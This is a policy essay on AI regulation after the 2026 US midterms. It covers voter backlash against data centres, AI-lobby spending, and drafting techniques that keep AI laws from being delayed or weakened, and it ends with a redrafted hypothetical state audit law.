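The November elections were a better test because people had to act on their opinions. Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes.

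It is less clear how much AI affected voters' choice of candidates. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23 percent of voters in an NBC exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. But Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, said at the event Mills covered that AI came last among the issues driving people's votes, at 1 percent.

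Both results can be right if the pollsters asked different questions. A voter who worries about prices, corruption and a data centre nearby can call all three major factors, but will probably name prices if asked for the single most important one. Legislators should therefore expect to lose votes over AI mostly in close races, or when voters connect it to another concern, such as electricity bills.

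Opposition to data centres is also a poor measure of support for safety laws. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes a survey that asked people to explain their opposition. Twenty-eight percent mentioned the environment, and 13 percent expressed distrust of AI or the industry. People who opposed data centres were more likely to support Democrats even after researchers accounted for party, ideology and background, but this doesn't prove that data centres changed their votes.

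#### What the money bought

Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress won. Public First, which wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). These win rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats.

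Close races are more informative, but the best-known count of them combines the results of two industries. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by 4 November. The groups spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races, but about $64 million of that came from cryptocurrency groups and went to one Ohio race.

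Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, lost his primary in June. Leading the Future had spent $8 million against him and Public First $15 million for him, so the side that spent more lost. The victory also brought setbacks, because OpenAI's staff protested and Greg Brockman, the company's president, dropped a planned $25 million donation. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, but he then backed state AI rules that its funders opposed. Manny Rutinel, an architect of the AI Act that Colorado had repealed in May, won a seat in Congress.

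This evidence partly supports Culpepper's argument. After the election, the main federal preemption bill moved toward leaving stricter state laws in place, as he would predict when an issue becomes prominent. But Democrats had also won control of Congress, and they might have made that change even if voters had never mentioned AI.

### How far can twelve cases be trusted?

The twelve cases are in the table because people wrote about them. If a lobbyist asks for a delay in a private meeting and the minister refuses, usually no one reports it, so the table probably leaves out many failed attempts to weaken or delay a rule.

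The answers are also one reading, made after the outcomes were known, and it is easy to call an issue prominent once the public has won. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) used a more careful method to study 43 disputes over AI systems, with a second researcher reviewing the first one's coding of each dispute. The reviewers disagreed with the coding in 12 cases, mostly because they had found evidence the first researcher lacked.

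A second researcher would probably change some answers here too. In the table, the cigarette warnings are marked "no" for unfinished rules because the Food and Drug Administration had finished its first set when companies sued. Someone who counted from when Congress ordered the warnings would answer "yes".

Some of the pattern may also be luck. The answers "recorded vote" and "prominent" together distinguish the two failed attempts from the other ten. Of the 66 possible pairs of attempts, six can be distinguished from the rest by some combination of two answers. If the failures had fallen at random, the chance of finding such a combination would therefore have been about one in eleven.

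Finally, the table can't separate the effects of public attention and sponsor loyalty, because all the prominent rules and none of the obscure ones kept their sponsors. Attention may keep sponsors loyal, or loyal sponsors may attract attention by fighting for a rule. If the broadband rules counted as prominent, which is arguable, sponsor loyalty would explain the two failures better than attention does.

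These conditions are still a useful list of weak points to check in a draft law, because separate evidence shows how opponents used most of them. Pi and colleagues advise people who challenge AI systems to treat implementation as a separate stage and keep up pressure after an initial victory. Legislators can do some of that work in advance through how they write a law.

### Leave less unfinished

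The simplest protection is to write duties that apply without further rulemaking. For example, a law can require incident reports to state what happened, when, which model was involved and who was harmed. Companies can then comply by email on the first day instead of waiting for an official form, which the agency can add later. The drawback is that legislators must settle details that an agency might understand better, and a mistake stays in force until they amend the law.

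Some duties do need technical standards, and for these the law can include a *fallback* that applies automatically if the standards are late. The fallback in the EU's AI Act was weak because the Commission could choose not to use it. A stronger version would let companies use any documented test method until the standard arrives, and protect them from fines if their choice was reasonable. But regulators would get test results that are hard to compare, and companies might have to change their methods when the standard arrives.

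A shorter wait before a law applies gives opponents fewer chances to weaken it. In a hypothetical case, a law with a 15 percent chance of being weakened in each legislative session before it applies has an 85 percent chance of surviving one session intact, but only a 61 percent chance of surviving three. The burden of a shorter wait falls mostly on small companies, which may not have a compliance department ready to start.

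Legislators can reduce that cost by staging the duties, so that cheap ones begin early and expensive ones later. Illinois did this by starting its disclosure duties a year before its audits. If anyone proposes to delay the audits in 2027, legislators will already have some disclosures to read. Staging may also have helped in Europe. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties that had not begun but kept the duties for general-purpose models, which had applied for a year. But the general-purpose duties also didn't depend on the missing standards, so staging can't fully explain the difference.

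### Leave less to one official

A law can limit how long an official may postpone it. A court relied on such a limit to throw out the delay of the chemical accident rule, but only after almost fourteen months, so a court ruling may come too late.

A better clause would end any postponement automatically after, say, 90 days unless the agency had completed the normal process for changing a rule. The same limit could apply to agreements like Colorado's not to enforce a law. A court could still suspend a law it thought probably invalid. Officials would have less flexibility when they have a good reason to wait, such as a replacement bill that is weeks from passing.

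One official or budget committee can also disable a law by refusing to fund its enforcement. A yearly fee on the companies the law covers can pay for enforcement without a new vote each year. If ten developers each paid $200,000, the agency could employ eight specialists at $250,000 each. Legislators would lose some control over the agency's budget, and the agency might become too close to the companies that fund it. That second risk is smaller if the law sets the fee and companies can't withhold it.

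Having more than one enforcer protects a rule when an official doesn't want to act. Colorado's replacement creates no new right for individuals to sue, according to the Colorado General Assembly. TSS Colorado's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing* quotes Javier Mabrey, a Democratic representative, regretting this before the final vote. The April agreement bound only the attorney general, so it would not have stopped job applicants from suing over a missing explanation if they had that right.

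Private lawsuits have drawbacks. Companies may pay to settle weak claims because a trial is more expensive, and courts may reach different conclusions about the same software. Allowing such lawsuits can also make opponents fight the whole bill much harder. Letting a second public body enforce the law avoids most of these problems, although both bodies may answer to the same party. Elections can strengthen or weaken enforcement. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won attorney general offices in five more states in November.

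### Protection from later legislators

Approval by voters is the strongest protection a law can have in an American state, but only some states allow it. California's voters strengthened their privacy law in 2020 and required later amendments to further its aims. Legislators who want to weaken such a law have to go back to the voters or persuade a court that their change is consistent with the law.

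But voters can only accept or reject the text as written, so any drafting error passes with it. Campaigns are also expensive, and the Swiss inheritance tax shows that a united industry can win one. The local votes on data centres suggest that AI measures could pass, but a ban on a building is much easier to explain than a duty to audit a model.

None of this stops Congress from overriding a state law. Floor preemption would leave stricter state laws in force, so companies would have less reason to seek a weak federal rule to escape strong state ones. But differences between states would remain, along with disputes over which rule is stricter. Only Congress can grant this protection, and a later Congress can take it away.

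### The case against protecting a rule

A protected rule is harder to correct, and AI rules will often need correcting. Suppose a California ballot measure sets a computing threshold for safety audits and requires a 70 percent vote in each chamber to change it, which is 28 votes in the 40-seat Senate. If better training methods made the threshold useless within two years, 13 senators could block an update that the other 27 and the entire Assembly supported.

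There is also a democratic objection to locking a rule in place. The legislators who replaced Colorado's AI Act had as much right to govern as those who passed it, and they had heard two more years of evidence. If the earlier legislators had locked the Act in place, the civil liberties and disability groups that supported the replacement could not have got it. Those groups were entitled to make that choice, even if they backed the replacement only because they expected something worse.

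Locks can also protect bad laws. An industry that won a weak safety law could use a lock to protect it from a stricter one.

The reply is that the starting point already favors a rule's opponents. A company that would save millions of dollars has a reason to attend every hearing, and the people a rule would protect mostly don't. Procedure in Washington also favors opponents. Congress can cancel a recent agency rule by a simple majority in the Senate, but a new AI law normally needs 60 votes to end debate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election. A majority that regrets a cancellation may therefore be unable to undo it.

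Each argument is right about a different kind of protection. Legislators can still repeal a law by public vote if it has fallbacks, early duties, steady funding, a second enforcer, or a clause that stops an official from postponing it indefinitely. These protections are easy to defend for almost any AI rule. A supermajority requirement prevents an ordinary majority from repealing the law, so it makes sense only for principles that are unlikely to become outdated, such as a right to know when software has rejected you. Even then, it should let an ordinary majority adjust the technical details.

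### Redrafting the audit law

The invented audit law from the opening section shows how the less drastic protections work together. The legislature postponed that law by a year, which was reasonable if the state had not licensed any auditors in time. A better draft of the law would have made that reason for delay much weaker.

| Question | Original law | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | AI developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | The same |
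| What must they do? | Hire an independent auditor every year and publish the findings | The same, and publish a summary of their own safety tests every three months |
| From when? | 1 January 2027 | Test summaries from 1 January 2027, and the first audit by 1 October 2027 |
| What if there are no licensed auditors? | The law doesn't say | Developers may use any auditor that publishes its methods and does no other business with them |
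| Who checks? | The state attorney general | The attorney general or the state auditor, funded by a yearly fee on developers |
| Who can delay it? | The law doesn't say | Officials can pause enforcement for up to 90 days, and only the legislature can extend this |
| What does a breach cost? | Up to $1 million for each missed audit | Up to twice the cost of the missed audit |

The last row addresses a different problem, a fine that is smaller than the cost of complying. If an audit costs $10 million, a developer that skips it and pays the original $1 million fine saves $9 million. Protecting the start date of such a law would achieve little, because companies could ignore the law once it applied.

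Now suppose the state licenses nobody by the end of 2026. The original law, with its one-year delay, would never apply to the model in the opening section, which its developer released in February 2027 and retired that December. Under the redraft, the developer would publish a summary of its tests by spring, and an outside auditor would report by October, while people were still using the model.

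The redraft delays the audit deadline by nine months, a real concession to companies. The first year's audit may also be worse, since an unlicensed auditor may be careless or lenient. If the state's eventual licensing rules required different methods, the developer might have to repeat part of a $10 million audit. These drawbacks are probably worth accepting for a fast-moving technology, but a state that expected licensed auditors by November could reasonably prefer to wait for them.

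Legislators could still postpone the audits in spring 2027 by an ordinary majority. They would have to do it in a recorded vote, after the first test summaries had come out.
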